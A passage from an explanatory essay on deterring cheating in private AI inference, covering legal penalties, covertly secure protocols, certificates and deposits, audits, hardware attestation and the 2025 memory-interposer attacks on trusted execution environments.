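HIPAA, the US health privacy law, also covers companies that handle patient data for hospitals. Federal guidance applies it even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key, so a private inference provider probably could not avoid it by arguing that the data was encrypted. Civil penalties reach about $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same provision. Someone who knowingly and unlawfully obtains patient data for profit can go to prison for up to ten years, and a provider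 that had rewritten its protocol software to unmask scans would find it hard to claim it did so by accident.

Such fines could change a provider's decision. At a 5% chance of detection, the diagnostic company in the earlier example expected to gain $950,000 from stealing a million scans and to lose only $800,000 in contracts. A €20 million fine would roughly double the expected loss and make the theft unprofitable, but a €2 million fine would add less than $100,000 and leave it profitable. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so a company has some reason to plan for the smaller fine.

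### Four conditions for deterrence

A legal penalty deters people only if someone is likely to notice the deviation, trace it to a person or company, prove it in court, and be able to enforce the penalty where the offender lives or keeps assets.

Noticing a deviation is the hardest condition to meet under a semi-honest protocol, because an altered share looks as random as a genuine one. New laws also change this condition the least, unless they give employees a reason to report their employer.

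How easily a provider can attribute a deviation to a client depends on how it sells its service. A hospital that signs a contract and pays from its own bank account is identifiable, but the provider still has to rule out a software fault or an intruder on the hospital's network. An anonymous client may hide behind a reseller, as the distillers of 2026 did, though Anthropic and OpenAI still linked several distillation campaigns to named companies.

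Cheating by a client is hard to prove because the provider's records are mostly ciphertexts and random-looking numbers, which the provider could have invented. If the client is a domestic hospital, a court can order it to hand over its keys, software and logs. An expert could then decrypt the hospital's original share, replay the exchange and check whether the next share matched. This is impossible if the client has disappeared. Some covertly secure protocols avoid the problem by producing a certificate of cheating that outsiders can verify.

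Enforcement depends on where the offender is. Ding worked in California, so US authorities could arrest and try him. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and an American judgment against a foreign company has little effect unless the company has assets or customers that the court can reach. Politics can matter too. The US government had named the companies it blamed for the distillation campaigns and already had the power to restrict exports to them, but it chose to wait.

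In the earlier examples, a known hospital had an 80% chance of a penalty after detection, and an anonymous client had a 1% chance. Multiplying the probabilities of the last three conditions shows how such different figures could arise. These numbers are also invented.

| After someone notices the attack | Domestic hospital | Anonymous foreign account |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of identifying the attacker | 95% | 20% |
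| Chance of proving it in court | 85% | 50% |
| Chance of enforcing the penalty | 99% | 10% |
| Chance of all three | 80% | 1% |

Heavier penalties would barely deter the client behind the foreign account. With a 10% chance of detection, raising the penalty from $5 million to $50 million would increase the expected penalty from $5,000 to $50,000, still far below the expected gain of $4.5 million. Identifying every such client wouldn't be enough either, because a court would still struggle to collect, so the chance of a penalty after detection would rise only to 5%.

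A US hospital that buys diagnoses from an anonymous foreign provider can't rely on HIPAA or the FTC to deter that provider from stealing its scans, however large the penalties are.

The law has much more effect on the domestic hospital, provided that somebody notices the attack. With a $5 million penalty and an 80% chance of having to pay it, attacking stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches about 3.6%. A semi-honest protocol does nothing to detect attacks, so detection has to come from employee tips, audits or luck.

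## Covert security, which catches cheats with a set probability

Covert security builds detection into the protocol instead of relying on tips or luck. If one party cheats, the other finds out with at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor ε.

A company may have little reason to fear being caught if the protocol has no built-in detection. In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) studied servers that jointly train a model on hidden data under semi-honest protocols. In most of these protocols, a dishonest server can add a number of its choice to the product of two hidden values. In simulations, this was enough to corrupt models and reconstruct exact training examples with essentially no risk of detection. The attacks target training, but they use the same kind of alteration as *Muse*, so they further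 weaken the case for relying on a company's reputation.

### What the definition promises

Aumann and Lindell wanted a model for people who would cheat if they could avoid being caught, in settings such as business, diplomacy and country club elections. Semi-honest security does not protect against such people, and in 2007 very few maliciously secure protocols were efficient enough to use.

Their first attempt at a definition covered only cheating parties whose messages no efficient test could tell apart from honest ones. However, the honest party may not run the test that would expose a cheat, and if the protocol prescribed that test, a cheating party could design its messages to pass. The definition also gave no guarantee against a party that accepted a one in a million risk of exposure, and such a party might learn everyone's secrets in every run.

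The second attempt required the protocol itself to catch any cheating party with probability at least ε. If a party cheats in only 1% of its runs, there is nothing to catch in the other 99%, so the overall chance of detection cannot exceed 1%. No protocol can therefore meet the requirement when ε is above 1%.

The final definition therefore requires that if a party's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest party detects it with probability at least ε·p. If ε is 1/2 and a party successfully cheats in 1% of runs, the honest party must catch it in at least 0.5% of all runs. The protocol must also practically never accuse an honest party.

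Aumann and Lindell give three versions of this definition, which differ in what they allow a cheating party to do.

| Version | Can the decision to cheat depend on the other side's input? | What a caught party may still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Failed simulation (weakest) | Yes | The other side's input |
| Explicit cheat | No | The other side's input |
| Strong explicit cheat (strongest) | No | Nothing |

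The two stronger versions add a "cheat" instruction to the ideal world. If the diagnostic company sends it, the trusted third party lets the cheating succeed with probability 1 − ε. The company then gets the hospital's scan, chooses the hospital's result and escapes detection. With probability ε, the hospital learns that the company cheated. In the middle version, the company gets the scan even when it is caught. Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting bank robbers keep the money when they are caught, which makes robbery more attractive.

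If ε is 1, the strongest version is equivalent to malicious security, but the middle version is not, because it would still let a company that was certain to be caught obtain the scan.

Aumann and Lindell originally claimed that designers could prove a component secure under any of the three versions and then safely build it into a larger protocol, but they withdrew that claim for the weakest version in their 2010 journal article. Private inference combines encryption, oblivious transfer and garbled circuits, so a designer has good reason to choose one of the two stronger versions.

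All three versions assume that the attacker controls the same parties from start to finish, so they don't cover an intruder who breaks into an honest hospital's computer halfway through a session. Nargis and Hasan extend the definition to such attackers in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*.

### Checking garbled circuits at random

Aumann and Lindell's protocol uses cut-and-choose, in which one party prepares several copies of something and the other inspects all but one. In terms of the hospital example, it works as follows:

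1. The hospital obtains the keys for its input bits by oblivious transfer, for every circuit the company is going to build.
2. The company sends several garbled circuits for the same computation. It also sends sealed commitments to the keys for its own input, the weights.
3. The hospital picks one circuit at random to keep, and the company reveals all the keys for the others.
4. The hospital decrypts those circuits and checks that each performs the agreed computation.
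5. The company unseals the keys that represent its weights in the remaining circuit, and the hospital evaluates it.

The inspection does not expose the weights, because the company has not yet indicated which keys represent them. The commitments stop the company from supplying good keys for the inspection and bad ones for the real computation. A company that builds one faulty circuit out of ℓ succeeds only if the hospital keeps that one, which happens with probability 1/ℓ. If it builds two, the hospital is certain to open at least one.

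Two circuits therefore give an ε of 1/2 for about twice the work of the semi-honest protocol, and ten circuits give 9/10. The figure for two circuits applies only to the weakest version of the definition, because the company can also attack through the oblivious transfer. For example, it can supply a bad key for the value 0 of the hospital's first input bit and a good key for the value 1. The protocol then runs normally if the bit is 1 and fails if it is 0, so the company learns the bit from whether the hospital complains.

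To prevent this, the hospital splits each bit into m random bits that together determine it. The company learns nothing unless it tampers with all m, and then it escapes with a probability of at most 2^(1−m). The journal article gives the combined result as

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

With three circuits and three shares per bit, the probability of catching a cheat is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. With ten of each, it is just under 9/10. The oblivious transfers can take up much of the running time, so counting only the circuits underestimates the overhead of the stronger versions.

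Delphi's garbled circuits for one CIFAR-10 photo take up about 3 gigabytes, so ten copies would take 30. Goyal, Mohassel and Smith (2008), in *Efficient Two Party and Multi Party Computation Against Covert Adversaries*, showed how to avoid sending most of this. The company generates each circuit from a short random seed and first sends only a hash, a fingerprint of a few dozen bytes. To open a circuit, it reveals the seed, and the hospital rebuilds the circuit and compares the hashes. The company sends in full only the circuit that the hospital evaluates, so ten copies would still need little more than 3 gigabytes. Both sides would have to build all the copies, but data transfer cost more than computation in the earlier price estimates.

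Cut-and-choose checks only the party that builds the circuits. In the attack from *Muse*, the client feeds an altered share into a correctly built circuit, so inspecting the circuits doesn't detect the cheating. Putting the whole network into one garbled circuit would leave no shares between layers to alter, but it would require sending far too much data. A 32-bit multiplication needs about 1,000 gates that each add 32 bytes. BERT's roughly 14 billion multiplications for a 128-token input would take about 450 terabytes, compared with BumbleBee's 6.4 gigabytes.

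The checksums in client-malicious protocols offer a better way to catch a client. If the secret number α could take only two values, a client that altered a share could guess how to adjust the tag and would be right half the time, so ε would be 1/2. Faust, Hazay and colleagues use short tags in this way to get covert security in *Putting the Online Phase on a Diet*. A provider that did the same would need a new α for every query. Otherwise, a client that guessed right once could keep cheating without being caught.

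### One run or many

If an attack needs k deviating runs and the protocol checks each independently, the attacker gets through all of them with probability

(1 − ε)^k

| ε | One run | Five runs | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 3% | One in a million |
| 9/10 | 10% | One in 100,000 | One in 10²⁰ |

A client that steals weights by the method in *Muse* needs far more than 20 runs, about 100,000 in the earlier example. Even an ε of one in 20,000 would catch over 99% of these clients before they finished. The average attacker would complete about 20,000 runs before it was first caught, so a slightly larger ε would be safer if a partial copy had some value.

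The anonymous client in the earlier example would have given up only if the provider could catch 97% of attacks. An ε of 1/2 reaches that rate for any attack that needs at least six runs, as long as a client cannot resume after being caught.

A provider that wants one patient's scan needs only one run, and at an ε of 1/2 it escapes detection half the time. If the client opens all but one of the circuits, the provider escapes one time in ten with ten circuits and one time in a hundred with a hundred. Later malicious protocols get much more security from the same number of circuits. In 2013, Lindell showed how about 40 circuits could reduce a cheating party's chance of success to one in a trillion, compared with one in 40 when all but one are opened. A client that needs an ε much above 9/10 should therefore probably use a malicious protocol.

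Stealing scans in bulk, by contrast, isn't worth risking a business for. With an ε of 1/2, the diagnostic company that hoped to collect a million scans worth $1 each would expect to get one before some hospital caught it, and with an ε of 1% it would expect to get 99. An employee paid to obtain a politician's scan might still take the risk, particularly because the evidence would point to the company.

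These calculations assume that each undetected run gives the attacker only a little information, but the definition of covert security does not guarantee this. In its ideal world, a party that cheats once without detection gets the other side's entire input, which is the model if the cheater is the client. The attack in *Muse* extracts only a few equations per query, but a proof of covert security would not rule out a better attack. A provider that wants to rely on (1 − ε)^k needs a separate proof that limits how much a single undetected deviation can reveal.

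### Certificates of cheating

Under the original definition, a hospital that catches a company cheating cannot prove it to anyone else, so the company's reputation suffers only with that hospital. Asharov and Orlandi argued in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) that this deterrent is especially weak when a powerful company deals with an individual, whom nobody would believe without evidence.

The proposed solution is public verifiability, in which the protocol gives the honest party a certificate of cheating that anyone can check. A dishonest party must not be able to produce a certificate against an innocent one, and publishing a certificate must not reveal the honest party's input.

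Signing every message isn't enough for the hospital to prove that the company cheated. When the hospital asks to open the faulty circuit, the company can stop replying, which leaves the hospital with a suspicion but no signed evidence. The hospital may also have to publish its own secret key to show what the messages meant, and the company could then use that key to read the scan.

Asharov and Orlandi's protocol uses signed oblivious transfer. The company submits the openings for every choice the hospital could make. The hospital receives the opening for its choice, along with a signature covering both, and the company does not learn which choice the hospital made. The company must therefore decide whether to continue before it knows if the hospital will find the fault.

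Stopping is a problem even without certificates, because Aumann and Lindell's basic protocol treats a party that stops at the critical moment as a cheat. They argue that an honest party can save its messages to disk and resume after a crash. That is reasonable for a company's server, but less so for a phone that has lost its connection.

Public verifiability can also reduce the ε that a protocol needs. In Asharov and Orlandi's version of the rule for when deviating pays, a party does better to be honest if

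ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f)

where U_c is the value of a successful cheat, U_h the value of an honest run and U_f the value, usually negative, of being caught. Suppose that a successful cheat is worth $200,000 to a company and an honest run almost nothing. If a cheated client could only cancel a $50,000 contract, ε would have to exceed 200,000/250,000, or 80%. If a certificate would cost the company $1.8 million in other business, any ε above 10% would be enough. Ignoring attacks on the oblivious transfer, the company would have to build six circuits in the first case and only two in the second. Asharov and Orlandi report that certificates themselves add little overhead.

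Designers have since looked for ways to add covert security to existing protocols automatically. In *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin presented the first general compilers, or recipes, for converting a semi-honest protocol into a covertly secure one that also produces certificates. One compiler is for protocols without private inputs, such as those that generate random numbers for later use. The parties run several copies of the protocol, and each inspects fewer than half of them, so at least one copy remains unopened. If there are five copies and each party inspects two, ε is 40%.

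The other compiler handles private inputs. Each party splits its input among m imaginary participants and acts for all of them, while the other party secretly monitors t of them. A cheating party must cheat through at least one of its imaginary participants, so ε, the probability of catching it, is t/m. For ε to reach 1/2, a two-party protocol has to become at least a four-party one.

### Deposits

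A certificate names the holder of a registered signing key. Being named is a serious threat to a hospital or a well-known laboratory, but someone who signed up under a false name can register another key. Faust and colleagues propose deposits for such cases. A judge holds the money while the protocol runs. If one party proves that another cheated, the judge destroys the cheater's deposit rather than giving it to the victim.

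The judge can be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money according to fixed rules. Blockchains charge for every step of computation, and earlier certificates required the judge to repeat an entire run of the protocol. Faust and colleagues have the parties sign commitments to their intermediate states, so the judge needs to recompute only one message. An interactive search can narrow the dispute further, to a single gate. In their test with three parties, a run without a dispute used 533,000 units of gas, which Ethereum uses to calculate fees. That costs about $3, assuming a price of 2 billionths of an ether per unit and $3,000 per ether. This is 15 times the estimated cost of a BumbleBee query, so a service would have to cover many queries with one deposit.

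Deposits could help a hospital that buys diagnoses from an unknown foreign company, because no court has to enforce the penalty. But the deposit has to grow with the number of clients, since a company that cheated 10,000 hospitals on the same day would lose a shared deposit only once.

The deposit needed from an anonymous client depends on how much each undetected run reveals. A client that is caught keeps what it learned in earlier runs and can resume the attack if it can return under a new name. The probability (1 − ε)^k then no longer protects the provider. With an ε of 1/2, a client that needs 100,000 undetected runs can expect to be caught about 100,000 times. If it loses an account each time, it needs about 100,000 accounts, roughly four times as many as Anthropic counted in the distillation campaigns. That would be difficult but perhaps not impossible for a well-funded attacker.

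A deposit of $50 per account would add $5 million to the cost of this attack, as much as the anonymous client in the earlier example hoped to gain. Many honest customers could afford $50. But if one undetected run revealed the whole model, the client would expect to lose only one deposit before succeeding, so the deposit would have to be almost $5 million to deter the attack. Whether deposits can work for open sign-up therefore depends on the same missing proof that a single undetected deviation reveals only a limited amount.

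No deposit can recover leaked weights. In the earlier example with 100,000 anonymous clients, suppose that no penalty deters the attackers and that a single undetected run is enough to leak the weights. An ε of 1/2 then lowers the chance of a leak from 63% to 39%, and the provider's expected loss from $12.6 million to $7.9 million. That may justify a small overhead, but most of the risk remains. Client-malicious security would remove nearly all of it.

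### Covert protocols for inference

Few covertly secure protocols have been built for private inference. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin say that comparatively few works use the covert model at all, even though it seems natural.

One reason is that the usual techniques do not suit inference. Damgård and colleagues explain that cut-and-choose requires a point at which a party can no longer cheat but can still open a copy without exposing a secret. Garbled circuits have such a point because one party can build them before either side's input enters the computation. Delphi's linear layers have none, because the provider multiplies the client's encrypted random numbers by its real weights during preprocessing, and opening a copy would reveal those weights. For the same reason, the simpler of the two compilers does not apply to this step.

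In *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues (2021) consider the narrower problem of a provider swapping its model. In their scenario, a regulator certifies a model as safe or fair, and the provider then has a reason to replace it. In their example, changing a single parameter made a fair model more accurate but unfair.

The provider first publishes 34,080 fingerprints of the certified model, each computed in a different way. During a query, the client secretly picks one of these ways, and the protocol computes that fingerprint from the model in use. A different model gives a wrong fingerprint for at least 3/8 of the choices, so ε, the probability of catching a swapped model, is 3/8. Without repeating the check, the design can bring ε close to 1/2 but not above it. Inside the protocol, the check runs 60 times faster than a standard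 hash function would and sends 36 times less data.

A low ε is adequate against this kind of cheating, because a provider saves money only if it runs the cheaper model repeatedly. After ten queries with the wrong model, its chance of having escaped detection is under 1%. A practical obstacle is the time needed to produce the initial fingerprints. Producing them for a million bits, enough for about 31,000 weights, took just under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to model size, BERT-base would need about five weeks, though only once.

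Sperling and Kulkarni describe a theft in which a model owner's rented server colludes with a client. The server returns the encrypted weights instead of the answer, and the client decrypts them. To prevent this, the owner hides test values among the client's data, which is possible because one ciphertext holds many numbers. The owner then helps to decrypt the answer only if the test results are right. For a model with 32,000 parameters, they put the chance of an undetected theft at about one in 10²⁸, and the tests use only 0.2% of the ciphertext's capacity.

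This result is impressive for a small model but falls short of covert security, which requires the honest party to identify the cheating one. When a test fails, the owner knows that someone cheated but cannot tell whether it was the server or the client, and so does not know which to penalise.

The most direct evidence about overhead comes from protocols with three servers, at most one of them dishonest. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) converts semi-honest protocols with an honest majority into covert ones that use about twice the resources, with an ε of 1/4. *ECHO* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at Ant Group, reduces the overhead much further. For ordinary arithmetic, its online phase takes 1.26 times as long as the semi-honest baseline and is more than 5.59 times faster than a maliciously secure protocol.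 On private machine-learning tasks, ECHO is up to 8 times faster than maliciously secure protocols.

Together, the two arithmetic figures imply that the malicious protocol took about seven times as long as the semi-honest one. Mosformer's malicious checks multiplied its online time by three or four and its total time by 1.8. The advantage of covert security therefore depends heavily on which malicious protocol a provider would otherwise use. At $0.20 per query, a 1.26-fold overhead adds $52,000 per million queries, and a 1.8-fold overhead adds $160,000. This comparison is rough because ECHO's figure covers only the online phase.

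### Have cheaper malicious protocols removed the need?

When Aumann and Lindell wrote their journal article, a leading malicious protocol needed a security parameter of at least 680, which determined how many copies of the circuit it had to make. Covert security, with three or ten copies, looked like an enormous saving. Malicious protocols have since improved so much that covert security now saves far less work.

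Covert security saves the least when it protects against clients, because SIMC and CRISP have already reduced the overhead of the tags well below what it was in Muse. Shorter tags could remove only part of the remaining overhead, and detection would no longer be almost certain, so a provider worried about its weights has little reason to use them.

Three-server protocols have also become more efficient. Li, Duan and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient 3PC for Binary Circuits with Application to Maliciously-Secure DNN Inference* that the best malicious protocol for binary circuits already sent no more data per gate than the best semi-honest one. It still needed more computation, which their work set out to reduce. ECHO suggests that covert security still has an advantage here, though perhaps a temporary one.

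Covert security is still most useful when there is no honest majority, as in any two-party service. In 2025, Wang and colleagues still described malicious security in this setting as inefficient. Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues (2026), in *Dishonest-Majority Secure Computation via PIR-Authenticated Multiplication Triples*, identify the bottleneck as generating authenticated random numbers, which the parties later use to multiply hidden values. These numbers do not depend on anyone's input, so the simpler compiler from Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin can be used to generate them. Covertly secure preprocessing with a maliciously secure online phase could therefore be a practical compromise for a two-party transformer service.

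## Audits and hardware attestation

Audits and attestation leave a protocol's messages unchanged, so a provider can add them to a semi-honest protocol without redesigning it. In an audit, someone examines what the parties built or did. In attestation, a processor signs a statement of which software it is running.

### What auditors can find

Experts reviewing the protocol's code would probably notice a garbled circuit that left out the client's mask, because somebody has to write the code that omits it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes a large code review in which the security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days on a Google service that processes private data on protected servers. Among other flaws, NCC Group found that the timing of messages could sometimes reveal which user had sent a query. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based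 platform beneath part of the service. Even a complete review covers only the code a company hands over, and a dishonest provider could run different code.

Logs show who changed a server's software and how many queries each account sent. They could expose an employee who installed an altered program, but not a client who altered a share, because the altered share would still look random.

Audits of procedures have a similar limit. Apple commissions quarterly reports on how it prepares and protects its private cloud servers. The auditor checks whether Apple's controls worked over the previous 12 months, but gives no assurance about the AI services that run on those servers.

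Test queries with known answers check the results directly. If a fraction f of answers is false and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are false, an auditor who runs 300 tests will catch the provider 95% of the time. At $0.20 per query, that costs $60. If only 0.1% are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests for the same detection rate, which costs $600.

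The formula assumes that the auditor can recognise a false answer, which is often impossible with a language model because many different answers are acceptable. If a provider sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model and each substituted answer were recognisable, 50 tests would detect the substitution more than 99% of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a statistical test for the realistic case, in which no single answer proves the substitution. The test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate on honest services was at most 6.9%. Testing answers cannot reveal that a provider has copied a scan if it still returns the right diagnosis.

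Random recomputation can detect altered shares. Each party generates its random numbers from a short seed and commits to the seed before the session. Afterwards, an auditor picks some sessions at random, asks for the seeds and inputs, recomputes every message, and compares the results with what was sent. The same formula applies, with f as the fraction of sessions in which a party deviated. If a provider stole 1% of all scans, recomputing 300 sessions would expose it 95% of the time. If it stole one politician's scan out of a million, even recomputing 10,000 sessions would have only a 1% chance of including the right one.

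The auditor in this scheme sees real scans and the model's weights, so both sides have to trust the auditor and agree to the arrangement in advance. Outside auditors of commercial language models rarely have such access. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that these auditors typically use the same interface as customers, with no control over sampling or internal logs.

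| Method | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Faulty or malicious code in the reviewed version | Different software on the live server |
| Log inspection | Unauthorised software changes, unusual query volumes | An altered share |
| Test queries | Wrong answers, a worse model | A stolen input, if the answers stay right |
| Random recomputation | Any wrong message in a checked session | Deviations in unchecked sessions |

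### How attestation works

Attestation addresses the main weakness of code review by linking the reviewed code to the running server. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed statement as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The client and server go through five steps:

1. As the server starts, its processor computes a hash of the software, called the measurement. On the Intel processors that Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes, one register holds the first measurement and others record the later stages of start-up.
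2. The client sends a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents the server from reusing an old statement.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a key that never leaves the hardware.
4. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with that of software it trusts.
5. If everything matches, the client sends its data, encrypted so that only the attested software can read it.

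The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the operating system and the administrators. An environment that holds a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine. The model inside works on readable data at nearly normal speed. In two applications that Duddu and He tested, hardware attestation added between 0.02% and 0.18% to the computation.

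*confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a small journal app that can send text, images or audio to a model on a rented Microsoft server. The app first checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what the machine booted, and separate evidence from the Nvidia graphics processor. If any check fails, it sends nothing. The app's open-source code contains the expected values for these checks, so the company cannot change them without releasing a visible update.

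Attestation identifies software but does not show that it is safe. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, in the system that processes WhatsApp messages for AI features (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). One arose because the server loaded configuration files after the processor had measured the software. A malicious employee of Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those files to load hostile code, and every user's phone would still have received the correct measurement. Separately, a researcher earned $150,000 for finding a flaw in Apple's private cloud software, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026).

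### Services that rely on it

Apple, Google and Meta use attested servers for AI features that are too demanding to run on a phone. As with homomorphic encryption, the client receives only answers, so the attack in *Muse* does not apply. The remaining danger is that the server misuses the input.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. Its threat model, stated in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, includes the company's own engineers, who must have no way around the privacy guarantees even during a severe outage. It also includes attackers who tamper with servers in the supply chain. Such an attacker should be unable to target a particular user without attempting to break the whole system.

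In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel and Nvidia chips. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to keep a cryptographically verifiable, append-only record of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, the attestation must rely on at least two independent vendors. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. According to InfoQ (2026), the expansion began as a preview over the summer, and Apple's own servers continue to run alongside it.

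Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) names three threats: insiders who abuse their access, attackers who exploit vulnerabilities, and accidental exposure. Google, rather than the phone, checks the server's measurement. Anderson and colleagues explain that the phone encrypts its data to a public key, and that Google's internal systems let a server use the matching private key only after checking its attestation. This should stop a rogue administrator from getting any data, but the data could still be exposed to outsiders or processed in unexpected ways if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

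Anderson and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, because Google also designs the chips that run the model. They considered homomorphic encryption and splitting the work among independent companies, and judged both far too slow for modern AI. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. In September 2026, Google gave the service persistent memory, according to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). The original design discarded a user's data after each session so that an intruder could not reach past queries. Stored memories presumably give an intruder more user data to look for.

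Meta launched Private Processing for WhatsApp in 2025, for tasks such as summarising unread messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) states that only the user's device and the selected protected servers can decrypt a request, and that the servers keep no messages after the session. WhatsApp's Incognito Chat now runs on the same system, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, and Pogorelec's *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026) describes the system's extension to AI glasses. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that such hardware does not settle the conflict between AI features and end-to-end encryption.

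### The physical attacks of 2025

Attestation depends on the signing key staying inside the processor. In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on protected memory, and at least two recovered signing keys. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. The same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker who records the traffic can gradually build a dictionary that translates ciphertexts back into values, which is enough to work out the signing key. Battering RAM instead redirects memory accesses while the machine is running.

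| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 (older servers) | About $50 | Not given |
| WireTap | DDR4 (older servers) | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (current servers) | Under $1,000 | 3 to 15 minutes |

Schneier (2025) gives the shorter time for TEE.fail in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* and adds that the attacker must also control the server's operating system. The longer time comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by a Ritual employee. TEE.fail's designers have published their interposer's schematics, according to SecurityWeek.

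With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a false statement about any software on any machine. According to the overview, the TEE.fail team forged a statement with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification gave it the highest trust level. Nvidia's protection for graphics processors relies on the same confidential virtual machines, so it can fail when they do.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company still does not try to prevent such physical attacks. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware update, and the weakness will last as long as the hardware does. This conflicts with the usual description of the technology. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper*, for example, adopts an industry definition under which the protected environment keeps data from the infrastructure's owner and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware", which current Intel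 and AMD chips do not reliably do. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains, manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for very low overhead, so clients have to trust whoever controls physical access to the servers.

Later work tries to establish who owns or operates the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney of Intel, 2026) proposes a signed certificate that links a particular processor to a named owner. A client could then reject an attestation from a machine in someone's home. *Mind the Gap* describes another design that combines the chip maker's signature with evidence from the data centre's operator.

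Neither kind of evidence would help if the attacker took the key from a machine inside the approved data centre, at least until someone discovered the theft. A certificate of ownership also does not protect against a dishonest owner.

### Who could open the server

A provider that owns its servers has the access these attacks need. The diagnostic company in the earlier example hoped to steal a million scans worth $1 each. The equipment costs $1,000, and even spending $50,000 on specialist labour would leave it most of the $1 million. It could then run altered software and send its clients attestations that pass verification. So attestation by an unknown company on its own machines is weak evidence that the company is honest, though it still protects against a hacker who gets in remotely.

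The same company would find the attack far harder if it rented servers from a large cloud provider. The overview of physical integrity describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An attacker would need an insider to install the interposer on a live machine and retrieve the results, and several people would probably know about it. The client still needs proof of where the server is. According to the overview, Microsoft and Amazon gave their customers a signed statement of the server's location in early 2026, while Google's standard confidential virtual machines had no equivalent.

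Even large companies don't always guard their own machines. Apple uses three data-centre operators, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, for physical security in the system that supports Private Cloud Compute (Apple, 2026). A dishonest technician might therefore work for a company the user has never heard of. Apple's rule against targeting individual users limits what such a technician could gain, because they could open a server but not choose whose queries reached it.

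Governments have less conspicuous options than an interposer. One is a national security letter, a US demand for records that usually comes with a gag order. These letters cover subscriber and billing records, not the contents of a scan, so the overview overstates their reach when it argues that an official with one could get everything through the cloud company's lawyers. A secret court order could go further and compel the operator to change its firmware or network. The overview also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of their processors and could be forced to disclose them. It quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks the technology is meant to make forced disclosure too expensive, not impossible.

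### Attested software around a semi-honest protocol

Attestation can also enforce a protocol instead of replacing it. Suppose each of the 50 hospitals runs its side of Delphi in a confidential virtual machine, and the provider accepts messages only from the approved client program. The program secures the connection with a key that it generated and that the attestation includes, so a hospital cannot have one machine attested and send altered shares from another. Staff can choose which scan to submit, but they cannot change the shares between layers without breaking into the virtual machine.

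Attestation would be much cheaper than most client-malicious protocols. If it added 0.18% to the estimated $0.20 cost of a BumbleBee query, a million queries would cost $360 more, compared with $100,000 more under a protocol that multiplied the cost by 1.5. The $360 excludes the cost of running the program in protected memory, and hospitals would have to buy or rent suitable machines.

The program has to keep every security-critical step inside the protected environment. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines designs that run part of the computation on ordinary hardware controlled by an attacker, and shows how reusing hidden noise can expose the model or let false results go undetected.

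The most serious problem is that the hospital owns the machine, and anyone who can put an interposer in it can extract the signing key and send whatever shares they like. This risk may be acceptable with a hospital, whose managers would have to involve technical staff in a deliberate theft. But attestation offers little protection against the anonymous client in the earlier example, who hoped to gain $5 million and could buy a server for the attack. Smaller devices are no safer. *TZ-LLM* (2025) protects a model on a user's own device but does not cover physical attacks on memory, because the Arm technology it uses does not enforce memory encryption.

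The provider could require the client program to run at an independent cloud company. The client would then lack physical access to the machine, but the hospital's scan would leave the hospital and its privacy would depend partly on that company. Attestation might also restore some protection against distillation, since the approved program could check prompts before masking them and refuse suspicious ones. It would still miss patterns across accounts.

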